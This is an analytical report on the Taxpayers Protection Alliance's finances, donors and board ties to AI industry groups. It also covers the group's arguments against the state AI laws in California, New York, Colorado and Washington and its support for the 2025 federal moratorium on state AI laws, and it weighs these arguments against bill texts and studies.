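# The Taxpayers Protection Alliance and its campaign against state AI regulation

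## Who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance and who pays for it

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (TPA) is a free-market advocacy group in Washington, D.C. David Williams is its president, and the group reported 12 employees for 2023. It is a different organization from the older British TaxPayers' Alliance.

TPA opposes the AI laws that states have passed or proposed and wants Congress to replace them with one national standard. Congress could do this through preemption, which lets a valid federal law override state laws on the same matter. TPA wants the standard to be "light-touch", by which it means broad rules against proven harm and no requirement that companies get permission before building or releasing a product. It supported the 2025 proposal in Congress for a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and it opposes antitrust action against the large technology companies.

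Many Washington groups hold these views, and some have far more money than TPA. TPA's finances still deserve scrutiny, partly because companies with a stake in these disputes have given it money, and partly because one of its directors went on to run an AI industry group that advertises for preemption.

### Origins, work and staff

Williams came to TPA from Citizens Against Government Waste, where he was vice president for policy. TPA's tax returns list 2011 as the year it was formed, and its tax exemption dates from October of that year, according to InfluenceWatch's *Taxpayers Protection Alliance (TPA)*, an entry in a directory of advocacy groups. One of its first reports, in July 2011, covered the salaries and benefits of members of Congress and their staff.

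TPA's stated subject has remained government spending, but it has interpreted that broadly. In 2014 it set up a website critical of the solar industry, and a year later it published a report on federal solar subsidies. In 2018 it joined dozens of other conservative groups and activists in signing a letter against a Trump administration plan to control the prices of some drugs under Medicare. In 2020 it ran a six-figure advertising campaign against legislation on surprise medical bills, calling the legislation a handout to insurers.

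Vaping became a large part of TPA's work around 2020. *Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, a profile by Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the tobacco industry and its allies, describes TPA testimony in several state legislatures against bans on flavoured nicotine products, and a rival meeting that TPA organised in Panama to coincide with a World Health Organization conference on tobacco. TPA therefore had experience of fighting state bills before AI bills became common. The mission statement in its tax returns does not mention technology, but it covers "the government's effects on the economy", which is broad enough to include almost any regulation.

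Dan Savickas, Juan Londoño and David McGarry have written much of TPA's material on AI. Savickas was director of policy in October 2025, according to Tobacco Tactics, and had earlier worked at FreedomWorks and Americans for Tax Reform, two other groups that campaign for lower taxes and less regulation. Tobacco Tactics' profile of TPA lists only some of the staff and doesn't include Londoño or McGarry, so their posts at that date are uncertain. Patrick Hedger, TPA's executive director during the 2022 fight over technology antitrust bills, had left by then.

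The five voting board members listed in TPA's tax return for the year to February 2024 were Williams, Stephen DeMaura (treasurer and secretary), Nathan Leamer, Mark Slobodien and Kristina Rasmussen. Only Williams was paid. TPA's mission statement refers to a "network of taxpayers", but the group has no members in the legal sense. It also told the tax authorities that it had no written conflict-of-interest policy, which federal tax law does not require.

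### Fourteen years of income

TPA is a 501(c)(4) social welfare group, a US tax status that allows it to lobby without publicly naming its donors. The main public source on its finances is Form 990, the yearly tax return in which US nonprofits report their income, spending and officers' pay. TPA's financial year ends in February, so "the year to February 2023" covers mostly 2022. ProPublica's *Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit returns, has figures for every year since the group began.

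| Year to end of February | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $146,250 | $115,822 |
| 2013 | $1,600,056 | $1,516,121 |
| 2014 | $261,816 | $286,465 |
| 2015 | $375,161 | $333,318 |
| 2016 | $480,765 | $379,430 |
| 2017 | $804,548 | $764,750 |
| 2018 | $830,155 | $603,992 |
| 2019 | $902,226 | $938,231 |
| 2020 | $2,476,355 | $2,321,047 |
| 2021 | $4,150,656 | $3,984,618 |
| 2022 | $2,341,772 | $2,394,002 |
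| 2023 | $32,317,323 | $31,967,411 |
| 2024 | $1,571,500 | $2,384,401 |
| 2025 | $2,009,443 | $2,037,236 |

TPA took in less than $1 million a year in its first eight years, except in the year to February 2013. In later years its income ranged from about $1.6 million to about $4.2 million, except in the year to February 2023, when it rose almost fourteenfold. It fell by 95 per cent the following year. Nearly all of the money in every year came from contributions. Revenue at a sister charity, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, grew from $81,500 in 2020 to more than $1 million in 2023, according to Tobacco Tactics.

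TPA's returns only partly explain the year in which it took in $32.3 million. Intellispect, a website that extracts data from nonprofit filings, shows that TPA paid $29,268,180 for "media services" to Plus Communications, an advertising and public relations firm in Arlington, Virginia. That was 92 per cent of TPA's spending that year. The next largest contractor received $377,500, and the law firm Akin Gump received $175,000 for lobbying. TPA kept about $350,000 of the year's income.

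It is harder to establish what the advertising was about, though some of it certainly concerned technology. In 2022 TPA ran advertisements against antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms. Walsh (2022), writing for the ad-tracking company AdImpact in *Internet Regulation*, put TPA's share of one campaign that began in late May at $11 million. Plus Communications also bought radio time for TPA that summer, and the paperwork in the public files of the broadcasting regulator, the FCC (2022), gives the subject as "Technology regulations". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Launches New Ad Featuring Former National Security Advisor* (2022) had earlier announced a "seven-figure" purchase for April.

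Even if all of the $11 million passed through Plus Communications, about $18 million of the firm's fee, minus the cost of the April advertisements, has no documented subject. Walsh's estimate covers a campaign then due to run until at least 11 July, so later technology advertising could account for part of the gap. But Congress was also fighting over drug prices in 2022, which TPA had campaigned on before. The choice of contractor doesn't show which subject the money went on either. Siviq's *Plus Communications* lists both NetChoice, a technology trade group, and the Pharmaceutical Care Management Association, which represents the companies that manage drug benefits, among the firm's nonprofit clients. There is therefore good evidence linking about a third of the year's money to the technology bills, while the rest could have gone on either subject or on something else.

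### Reported donors

None of this shows who gave the $32.3 million. TPA has to list its large contributors for the tax authorities, but the public copy of its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to February 2024 has the word "restricted" where the names and amounts would be. Outsiders have only patchy information about TPA's donors, which comes from the donors themselves, journalists and critics.

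The best evidence about TPA's funders comes from Google itself. *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, Google's list for 2025, names TPA among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team, but gives no amounts. The relationship dates back to at least April 2022, when Politico's technology newsletter called TPA "funded in part by Google". The Tech Oversight Project's *Google-backed Taxpayers Protection Alliance Releases Poll Showing Support for Antitrust Legislation* (2022) reproduced the passage. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for stricter antitrust law and had a motive to publicise the link, but Google's own list confirms it.

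Being on that list is weak evidence of shared views, though, because Google also names the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, whose politics are far from TPA's. A company of that size pays for access and goodwill across the political spectrum. The amount that went to TPA is missing, and it might have shown how much Google valued the group.

Amazon has also given money to TPA. A shareholder proposal on the website of ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social questions, names TPA among the lobbying groups Amazon supports, based on Amazon's list of recipients of $10,000 or more in 2023. An earlier version on the website of the investor network PRI makes the same point about 2021. According to both proposals, Amazon's disclosures are inadequate because they omit how much it actually paid.

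InfluenceWatch reports that Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug industry's main trade group, gave TPA $65,000 in 2019 and $60,000 in 2020. The gifts may have been made a year earlier, because those years match the dates of the news articles InfluenceWatch cites, and such articles rely on tax returns released long after the gifts are made. Either way, the gifts made up well under a tenth of TPA's income.

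The same directory lists the Alliance on Antitrust, a nonprofit with funding from Google and other technology companies, as a contributor to TPA. It cites a June 2021 article by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, but gives no amount. It also repeats, again without amounts, critics' claim that TPA belongs to the political network of the industrialists Charles and David Koch and took money from three groups in it: Americans for Job Security, American Encore and Freedom Partners. TPA's returns show a total income of $261,816 in the year to February 2014, so a gift of $1 million or more "in 2013" could only have arrived in January or February of 2013.

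### The contract with Williams's own firm

Critics have long pointed to TPA's odd management arrangement. TPA stated in an older tax filing that it had handed "the management duties and the daily activities of the organization" to MLM Consulting, LLC, according to InfluenceWatch, which quotes the filing from a 2015 Energy and Policy Institute report. Williams, TPA's president, was the firm's sole owner. He was therefore also the nonprofit's main supplier, and the return showed payments to his company but no salary for him.

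Tobacco Tactics still describes the contract as current, but TPA's recent returns contradict that. Groups filing Form 990 must state whether they have delegated management to "a management company or other person". TPA answered "No" in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to February 2022, and again two years later. In both returns it also denied any business transaction with an officer above the reporting threshold and left the line for management fees blank.

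TPA most likely ended the MLM contract and put Williams on the payroll during 2020 or early 2021. ProPublica shows no pay for him up to the year to February 2020, then $124,000 the next year and $226,800 the year after. It also marks each return from 2014 to 2021 as reporting a conflict-of-interest transaction, and none since. In the year to February 2025, Williams earned $280,000, about 14 per cent of TPA's spending.

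### The tie to the AI industry's campaign

TPA's closest connection to the AI industry is Leamer, a board member since 2020. He is also executive director of Build American AI, which began work in October 2025 as the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at Build American AI's launch that the super PAC had announced $100 million in funds. Build American AI planned to spend eight figures on advertisements for federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation. As a nonprofit, it does not have to disclose its donors.

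In early 2026 Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported in *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* that Leamer oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption. It also found a payment to TPA from American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) that DeMaura, TPA's treasurer, founded in 2022. Both DeMaura and Leamer were then vice presidents at Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. That year American Resolve raised $505,000 from donors it did not name and spent $266,405, of which $200,405 went to Targeted Victory and $20,000 to TPA.

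The same firm, Targeted Victory, also has links to the AI groups. Its co-founder Zac Moffatt is one of the two heads of Leading the Future. Jill Barclay, a former managing director of the firm, is secretary of American Resolve and president of Build American AI.

The grant was small, at less than 1 per cent of TPA's income whichever financial year it fell in. The overlap of people matters more, because a paid advocate for preemption sits on the board of a group that presents itself as a watchdog for taxpayers and has no written policy on conflicts of interest. Neither Axios nor Transformer reports any payment from Leading the Future or Build American AI to TPA. TPA told Transformer that it did not comment on grants, and DeMaura did not respond.

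Leamer responded that Transformer, its editor and its staff had worked for or taken money from organisations including Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center. He said all of them were committed to "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". The reply has some force because the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer, which is relevant when judging which stories it chooses to pursue. But Transformer publishes a list of its donors, while Leamer did not provide one for Build American AI, American Resolve or his earlier project when Transformer asked. His objection also doesn't change the facts in American Resolve's returns, which anyone can look up.

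Leamer's critics should follow the same rule. Gifts from Google and Amazon give TPA a reason to favor a particular position on technology regulation, and Leamer's job gives him a stronger one. It is much less clear that the money changed what TPA said. Companies tend to fund groups that already agree with them, and TPA was arguing against price controls and product bans years before state AI laws became an issue. Distinguishing influence from agreement would require the dates and amounts of the gifts, which the public record doesn't include for Google or Amazon. The best evidence would be a case in which TPA changed its position after a gift or kept one that hurt a donor.

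A motive does not make an argument wrong. If TPA says that a state bill would impose a certain duty on developers, readers can check the text of the bill. Funding should matter more when outsiders cannot check the claim, such as a forecast of lost investment or TPA's suggestion that it speaks for taxpayers, when it has no members and will not name its donors. Funding also affects how much weight to give a coalition letter, because ten signatures from groups that share funders and directors should count for less than ten from groups that do not.

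## The case against state AI bills in California, Colorado, New York and Washington

TPA set out its general position on AI regulation in *Getting Smart About AI*, a January 2024 policy brief for Congress. In *TPA Releases Policy Brief Regarding Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), Williams urged lawmakers to move in small steps and to find out what existing regulators could already do before giving them new powers. TPA expanded on its position in March 2025, when it responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. That response contains the fullest account of the reasoning TPA has applied to state bills.

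### TPA's principles

Williams, Savickas and colleagues, in *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, start from the view that companies should not need permission to build or release AI. They point out that the United States, which has regulated technology lightly, has 20 of the world's 25 most valuable companies, while Europe has regulated heavily and has few major technology companies. They also argue that no official can know enough about such a fast-moving industry to foresee what a rule will do, and that a regulator's mistake affects every company at once. The comparison with Europe is weak evidence because the General Data Protection Regulation, the oldest of the European laws they name, took effect in 2018, when Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were already very large.

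TPA wants rules for what AI products do, not for AI models in general. Because AI will end up in many kinds of goods, TPA thinks a general AI law would be like trying to regulate every product that contains steel at once. TPA would address each problem separately and try existing law first. For example, the Federal Trade Commission already pursues fraud and could pursue AI-assisted fraud in the same way. The steel analogy works well against a law that covers AI wherever it appears, but less well if the technology itself is dangerous, as explosives are, which governments control before anyone misuses them.

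The slogan "regulate performance, not process" comes from Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, whom TPA quotes at length. In his example of credit scoring, a process rule would make lenders train their models on diverse data, while a performance rule would make them check that the models assess risk accurately for every protected group and let them choose the method. TPA itself argues more narrowly that a product's design should not matter unless the product harms consumers in ways that existing law forbids. Castro's performance rule would require lenders to test their models even if no one had complained, whereas TPA's approach would mostly apply only after harm was proven.

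TPA also wants lawmakers to abandon the disparate-impact test, under which unequal outcomes between groups can indicate discrimination even if nobody intended it. TPA argues that income, location and personal preference all produce such gaps, so the test would cast suspicion on many legitimate products and make companies that fear lawsuits more cautious. Castro's rule does not conflict with this position, because equal accuracy differs from equal outcomes. But a lender following the rule would still have to compare results group by group, and disparate-impact claims begin with the same kind of comparison.

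TPA's last principle is to distrust rules that leading companies ask for. Large firms can afford compliance and their smaller rivals often cannot, so TPA suspects the early leaders in AI of seeking regulation to protect their position, a practice economists call regulatory capture.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, concerned frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Its main duty, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, was that a developer that spent $100 million on a model would have to write, publish and follow safety protocols of its own choosing. Lin explained in *California's AI safety bill is under fire* that the developer would also have to take "reasonable care" to prevent serious harm, and that the state attorney general could sue if it did not. The harms Wiener had in mind were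 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to the website CaliforniaCompute, and the legislature sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quoted his objection that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system and ignored whether the system was being used in a risky setting. His objection is close to TPA's argument for regulating uses. But in his veto message Newsom also called for "proactive guardrails" and promised that California would not abandon its responsibility, positions TPA would not accept.

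TPA left little public record of its own opposition to SB 1047. It is not a named signer of the industry letter of 28 August 2024 against the bill. It did sign a May 2024 letter to Congress on AI policy, published by the R Street Institute (2024), a free-market think tank. TPA's March 2025 comments mention the California bill only in passing, as one of two "comprehensive AI bills" that states had passed, though that description fits poorly because the bill applied only to models costing $100 million or more.

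The cost threshold is also the supporters' best answer to the comparison with steel, because very few developers spend that much on a model. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety rules, called the bill a "light touch" first step. TPA uses the same phrase for the opposite position.

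Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to write and carry out plans for managing catastrophic risk and to publish reports on their models (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and, once again, "very light-touch". TPA seems to have taken no separate position on it. The closest is McGarry's complaint in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (2026) about a patchwork of "heavy-handed and ill-considered regulations" in California, Colorado and New York. McGarry did not say which laws he meant or what was wrong with each, so it is hard to know whether TPA objects to SB 53's requirements or only to a state imposing them.

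### New York's RAISE Act and S7263

New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed required the largest AI companies to create safety and security protocols for severe risks such as help with making biological weapons, according to the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes, and a person familiar with the talks told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025) that her version dropped, among other things, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm. That ban was the provision closest to the permission requirement TPA fears. Hochul signed the act in December 2025. In August 2026, Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks state AI bills, listed it as enacted, along with another New York law on transparency and safety for developers.

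The main record of TPA's position on the RAISE Act is a mistaken heading. On 12 February 2026, TPA's Consumer Center director sent Hochul a letter headed *Urging the Governor to Veto the RAISE Act* (Smith, 2026), but the letter is about a tax on nicotine products, and Hochul had signed the act almost two months earlier. The heading may be left over from an earlier letter that did ask for a veto. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* opposed the act and had nine signers, most of them trade associations and think tanks, but TPA was not one of them.

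TPA said much more about S7263, a bill to make AI developers liable when their models give the kind of advice licensed professionals give, such as legal or medical advice. The bill cleared a Senate committee on 4 March 2026 but was not among the enacted laws on Steptoe's August list. Londoño (2026) argued in *New York’s Wrong State of Mind for AI* that it would hurt people on low incomes most, because they often cannot afford a professional and would get no advice without AI. Londoño also objected that a company would be liable even if it had warned users about the model's limits, and suspected that the bill was really meant to protect professionals' pay.

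The point about low incomes is serious. Liability may steer people from chatbots to lawyers, but many people can't afford a lawyer. Still, S7263 is awkward for TPA because it followed TPA's principles in one respect, by attaching liability to the output of models and leaving their design alone. Londoño agreed that safeguards in high-stakes situations were worth discussing but proposed none, leaving open which harmful outputs developers should be liable for.

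TPA has since turned to the data centres that AI needs. In May 2026 its *State Bill of Shame* attacked New York's S9144A, which would halt state permits for data centres for more than three years.

### Colorado's SB24-205

In 2024, Colorado passed SB24-205, the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as housing, employment and health care. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), its main provisions would require developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", run risk management programs, carry out impact assessments and tell consumers about the system.

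This is a process law of the kind TPA opposes, and TPA cited it as a bad example in its March 2025 comments, its testimony in Washington state and McGarry's article. Others made the case against it in more detail. In CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*, State Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell said the law had driven some technology businesses away, though her remark is weak evidence because she opposed the law. Supporters saw the pressure on the law differently, and a Tech Policy Press account of the August 2025 special session describes industry groups working to delay and weaken it while consumer advocates backed a simpler version.

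The law never took effect. The legislature first postponed it to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court on free speech and equal protection grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. EPIC, a privacy group, criticised it for not letting people sue companies that violate their rights.

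### Checking TPA's account of Washington's HB 2157

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2157* (2025) followed the Colorado model but added a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach. Londoño testified against it on 14 January 2026. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Testifies Against Proposed AI Regulation in Washington State* (2026) objects to "significant reporting requirements", "intolerable amounts of legal liability" and lawsuits that would enrich trial lawyers but seldom protect consumers.

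TPA was right that the bill would have created real paperwork for businesses. It covered AI systems used for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and parole. A business using one would have needed a risk management program and a written impact assessment with at least nine parts, before first use and again before any significant update. It would have had to keep the records, including raw test data, for at least three years after it stopped using the system. It would also have had to tell consumers how the system worked and, in many cases, explain decisions that went against them. The word "reporting" is slightly misleading, since the bill did not require businesses to file any of this with the state.

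Much of the burden would have fallen on small businesses. The bill exempted developers with annual revenue of $100,000 or less, a very low threshold, and set no minimum size for businesses that merely used a system. A landlord with a few flats who let screening software choose between tenants could have needed an impact assessment. The bill would have eased compliance somewhat by presuming that businesses following a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, met the related requirements, and by letting one assessment cover several similar systems.

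The text gives less support to the claim of "intolerable" liability. The lawsuit clause would have let a court order a business to stop breaking the law and to pay the other side's reasonable legal costs. It did not provide for damages, though it left other legal remedies in place. A business would have had a defence if it fixed the problem within 45 days of discovering it, gave the person suing evidence of the fix and otherwise complied with the law. If a business had met its documentation duties, the court would have started from the presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

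TPA's concern about lawyers is better founded than its language suggests. The clause let "a person" sue over any violation and did not explicitly require them to show an injury. Legal fees were the only money that could be recovered. A lawyer could have sued over a missing document and offered to settle for fees. The 45-day defence would have protected businesses that reacted quickly, so such suits would have worked mainly against businesses that did not know about the defence or could not comply in time.

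Pincus, a supporter, told the committee in *HB 2157 (High-risk AI systems) testimony, follow-up mail, and thoughts on amendments* that private lawsuits were especially important because the state was short of money. If the attorney general has no budget for AI cases, a law that only the attorney general can enforce may do very little. Pincus added that impact assessments were already good practice in the industry.

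The comparison with steel does not fit HB 2157 either. The bill excluded spreadsheets, spell-checkers, video games and most chatbots, and it singled out particular uses, as TPA recommends. It defined discrimination as "unlawful" treatment or impact, which ties the definition to existing legal standards. The bill does conflict with TPA's position on process, because a company could have completed all its documents, sold a system that discriminated, and still gone to court with a presumption in its favour. TPA warned against this in its March 2025 comments, and that objection would have been a better argument than the one about trial lawyers.

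CCIA (2026), a technology trade association that testified on the same day, also complained that the bill's definitions were vague. The definition of "consumer" is a good example. It excluded anyone acting in an employment context, even though the bill covered decisions about access to employment, so it is unclear whether job applicants had any protection.

On 27 January the committee approved a revised version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026), which widened the exemptions for health care and finance but kept the lawsuit clause. The bill stalled in the House and died there in February, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2157*. TPA got the result it wanted, but there is little reason to credit it with the defeat, because the committee had backed the bill after hearing TPA's testimony and larger industry groups also opposed the bill.

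### A model law on AI taxes

TPA has also written a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation in which state legislators and private-sector members agree on model bills, adopted it in July 2025. Any ALEC legislator can introduce it in a state legislature.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) includes text that would bar a state from taxing AI products, subscriptions or income more heavily than comparable software, and from classifying AI services as telecommunications unless it did the same for similar software. The text would also forbid any tax aimed specifically at the computing power used to develop or run AI. New York's "Robot Tax Act", which the R Street Institute listed among the worst state AI measures of 2025, was one proposal of the kind the text is meant to stop.

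TPA applies the old idea of neutral taxation to subsidies and tax breaks as well as to taxes. McGarry's article criticised the White House for proposing grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI, which AI companies would presumably welcome. But the model law rests on the assumption that AI has no special public costs. Under it, a state could not, for example, tax AI alone to make AI companies pay for retraining displaced workers. The law would also be an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could easily repeal it.

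### Whether the leading companies wanted these laws

The capture argument fits SB 1047 poorly. Axios reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Support from two leading developers in a divided industry does not show that the industry wrote the bill for its own benefit. Capture works by imposing costs on smaller competitors, but the bill would not have required a company that spent less than $100 million on a model to write a safety protocol.

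In its comments, TPA made the point about AI regulation in general and did not apply it to SB 1047. The point is stronger against bills like HB 2157, whose paperwork would have burdened small firms most, although the industry's trade association opposed that bill too. The cost to small businesses is a good enough objection whether or not large companies intended it. And if a company's support for a rule is grounds for suspicion, so is its opposition, and Google, which opposed SB 1047, is one of TPA's donors.

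### Whether the harms are hypothetical

TPA wants regulators to address real-world outcomes rather than "hypothetical harms". This is reasonable for credit scoring or hiring, where mistakes are common enough to measure and a court can often correct them. Frontier bills cover rarer and much worse events. Supporters of these bills reply that a rule that applies only after harm occurs is useless against a biological weapon, and that existing law punishes the attacker but imposes no prior duties on the company whose model helped.

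The evidence on that risk is mixed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with existing weapons; the higher one concerns new weapons. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, where help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

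The trial is better evidence of what people could do, because it measured people at a laboratory bench, while Anthropic's threshold is a company's judgement about its own product. But the models in the trial dated from mid-2025, more than a year before Opus 5.5, and AI has improved quickly since. A trial of 153 people could also miss a modest effect, and its participants were novices, so it is weak evidence of how much a model could help someone with training. TPA can fairly say that nobody has shown that AI has made such an attack easier in practice. It would have a much harder time arguing that the risk is too speculative to justify a law that requires a few of the richest developers to write and follow a safety plan.

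## The case for a national standard that overrides state AI laws

TPA's case for preemption depends on the claim that state AI laws have effects beyond the states that pass them.

In their March 2025 comments, Williams and colleagues accept that states usually work well as "laboratories for democracy", where governments try different policies and learn which are best. They argue that this approach fails for digital services. A provider may be in one state and its users in many others. The provider often cannot tell who its users are or where they are, and users can hide their location with a virtual private network. A company therefore cannot safely apply one state's rules only to that state's residents, and has to prepare for every state's rules.

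In July, TPA president Williams (2025) argued in *In Support of the AI Moratorium and Sports Betting Misinformation* that a restrictive law in one state stifles other states' approaches and can become a de facto national standard. A company that cannot separate its users by state will tend to follow the strictest rule everywhere, so a California law will in effect apply to Texans.

This is the stronger part of TPA's argument, but it weakens the claim that companies face fifty sets of rules. A company that follows California's rules everywhere has only one set to obey, so its complaint is about how strict those rules are and who wrote them. Costs multiply only where state laws conflict or require separate paperwork, and the laws on frontier models have so far tended to be similar. A bill that Illinois lawmakers passed in 2026 borrowed from the California and New York laws, according to the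 Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are*, though it added a requirement for an independent audit.

TPA also overstates the difficulty of locating users. The newsletter in which Williams defended the moratorium also praised legal sports betting for moving gamblers to "transparent, state-regulated platforms". Online betting companies must check that each customer is in a state where betting is legal. The checks cost money and involve collecting location data, but they are clearly possible. The problem hardly arises for a law like California's SB 53, whose duties depend on the developer and its models, not on where each user is.

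### The $112 billion figure

TPA's main evidence on cost comes from privacy law. Williams and colleagues wrote that studies estimate the patchwork of state privacy laws "has cost the American economy up to $112 billion per year". Their footnote cites one study, *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank.

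The figure is what Castro and his co-authors called a "rough cost projection". They estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, the cost to businesses outside the state passing each law would be $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Only California, Virginia and Colorado had comprehensive privacy laws at the time. The Buckeye Institute, another free-market group, used the same numbers in *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023) and kept the condition that all 50 states pass laws. TPA dropped that condition and changed "could" to "has".

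The condition has still not been met. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws by January 2026, and most had followed Virginia's model, according to Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber wants a federal privacy law, so it has no reason to play down the differences between states. However, Crenshaw also said that California and Maryland had stricter rules, and that California's latest rules would probably cost more than $4 billion.

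The model is also a poor measure of a patchwork. ITIF counted how many of 15 kinds of privacy restriction each state had passed, then added the restrictions in other states, weighted by those states' share of industries that rely on consumer data. It adjusted for how much software each industry used and looked for a relationship with the industry's earnings. The state scores reflect the number of restrictions, not whether they conflict, so fifty identical laws would score the same as fifty contradictory ones with the same number of restrictions.

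An earlier ITIF estimate further complicates TPA's argument. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *ITIF warns in research report*, ITIF estimated in 2019 that a single national privacy law similar to California's or Europe's would cost $122 billion a year. This figure is not strictly comparable with the $112 billion, which leaves out costs inside the state that passes a law. But the two figures suggest that the content of a law can matter as much as the number of laws.

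The ITIF study of privacy laws does not estimate the cost of state AI laws. Privacy laws cover a large range of businesses that handle personal data, while laws on frontier AI cover a handful of developers. Laws on AI in hiring or lending are more like privacy laws, so TPA's concern about repeated compliance costs is plausible for them, though the study does not show how large those costs would be.

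### The moratorium of 2025

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for the R Street Institute, that the moratorium would have covered laws specifically targeting AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States and cities could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like comparable software.

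Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, not the 60 votes often required to end debate. But Senate rules exclude provisions with no real budgetary purpose from such bills. Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding, and the parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, allowed it.

On 30 June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz offered a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers, according to Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025). EPIC (2025) pointed out that a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, as many laws written to restrict AI arguably would. Blackburn then turned against the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Gundani,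 *AI Regulation and Federalism*, 2025).

TPA appears to have published nothing on the moratorium before that vote, but it became much more active afterwards. The *American Spectator* ran "Don't Let California Write America's AI Laws" on 15 July, Londoño discussed the moratorium on a St. Louis radio station on 17 July, and Williams published his defence on 18 July. In August, Londoño (2025) repeated in *Summer Reading* that "a moratorium needs to be passed".

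Williams argued mainly that state laws make compromise in Congress harder. Once a friendly state has passed most of what one side wants, in his view, that side has little reason to bargain, and Congress must either rush out a bad law or give up on passing one. He thought a pause of only a year or two would leave the same problem in place, and that Congress had to block state laws before it could write a comprehensive federal law.

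Williams has a point about leverage, but a long moratorium would also give leverage to companies that are happy with no new rules, since they could get their way by letting negotiations fail. State laws pressure those companies to accept a federal deal, and Williams offered no way to apply similar pressure during the pause.

### What the moratorium's opponents feared

That was close to the opponents' main objection, that Congress would remove protections without replacing them. More than 140 organisations signed a letter against the House version, arguing that Congress had failed to pass comprehensive protections while both Republican and Democratic states had acted (EPIC, 2025). A group of 260 state lawmakers from both parties warned Congress that the moratorium would cut short democratic debate in the states (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025). Forty state attorneys general also objected.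 Gundani adds a practical argument for local control, because people often complain first to local officials when a school adopts facial recognition or an employer uses an algorithm to hire.

Conservatives made up a substantial part of the opposition to the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to let states protect their citizens. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Texas, was among the lawmakers in Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, warned that the moratorium would sweep away laws against AI-generated pornography, including images of children. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes that warning and one from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company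 Anthropic, who feared "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

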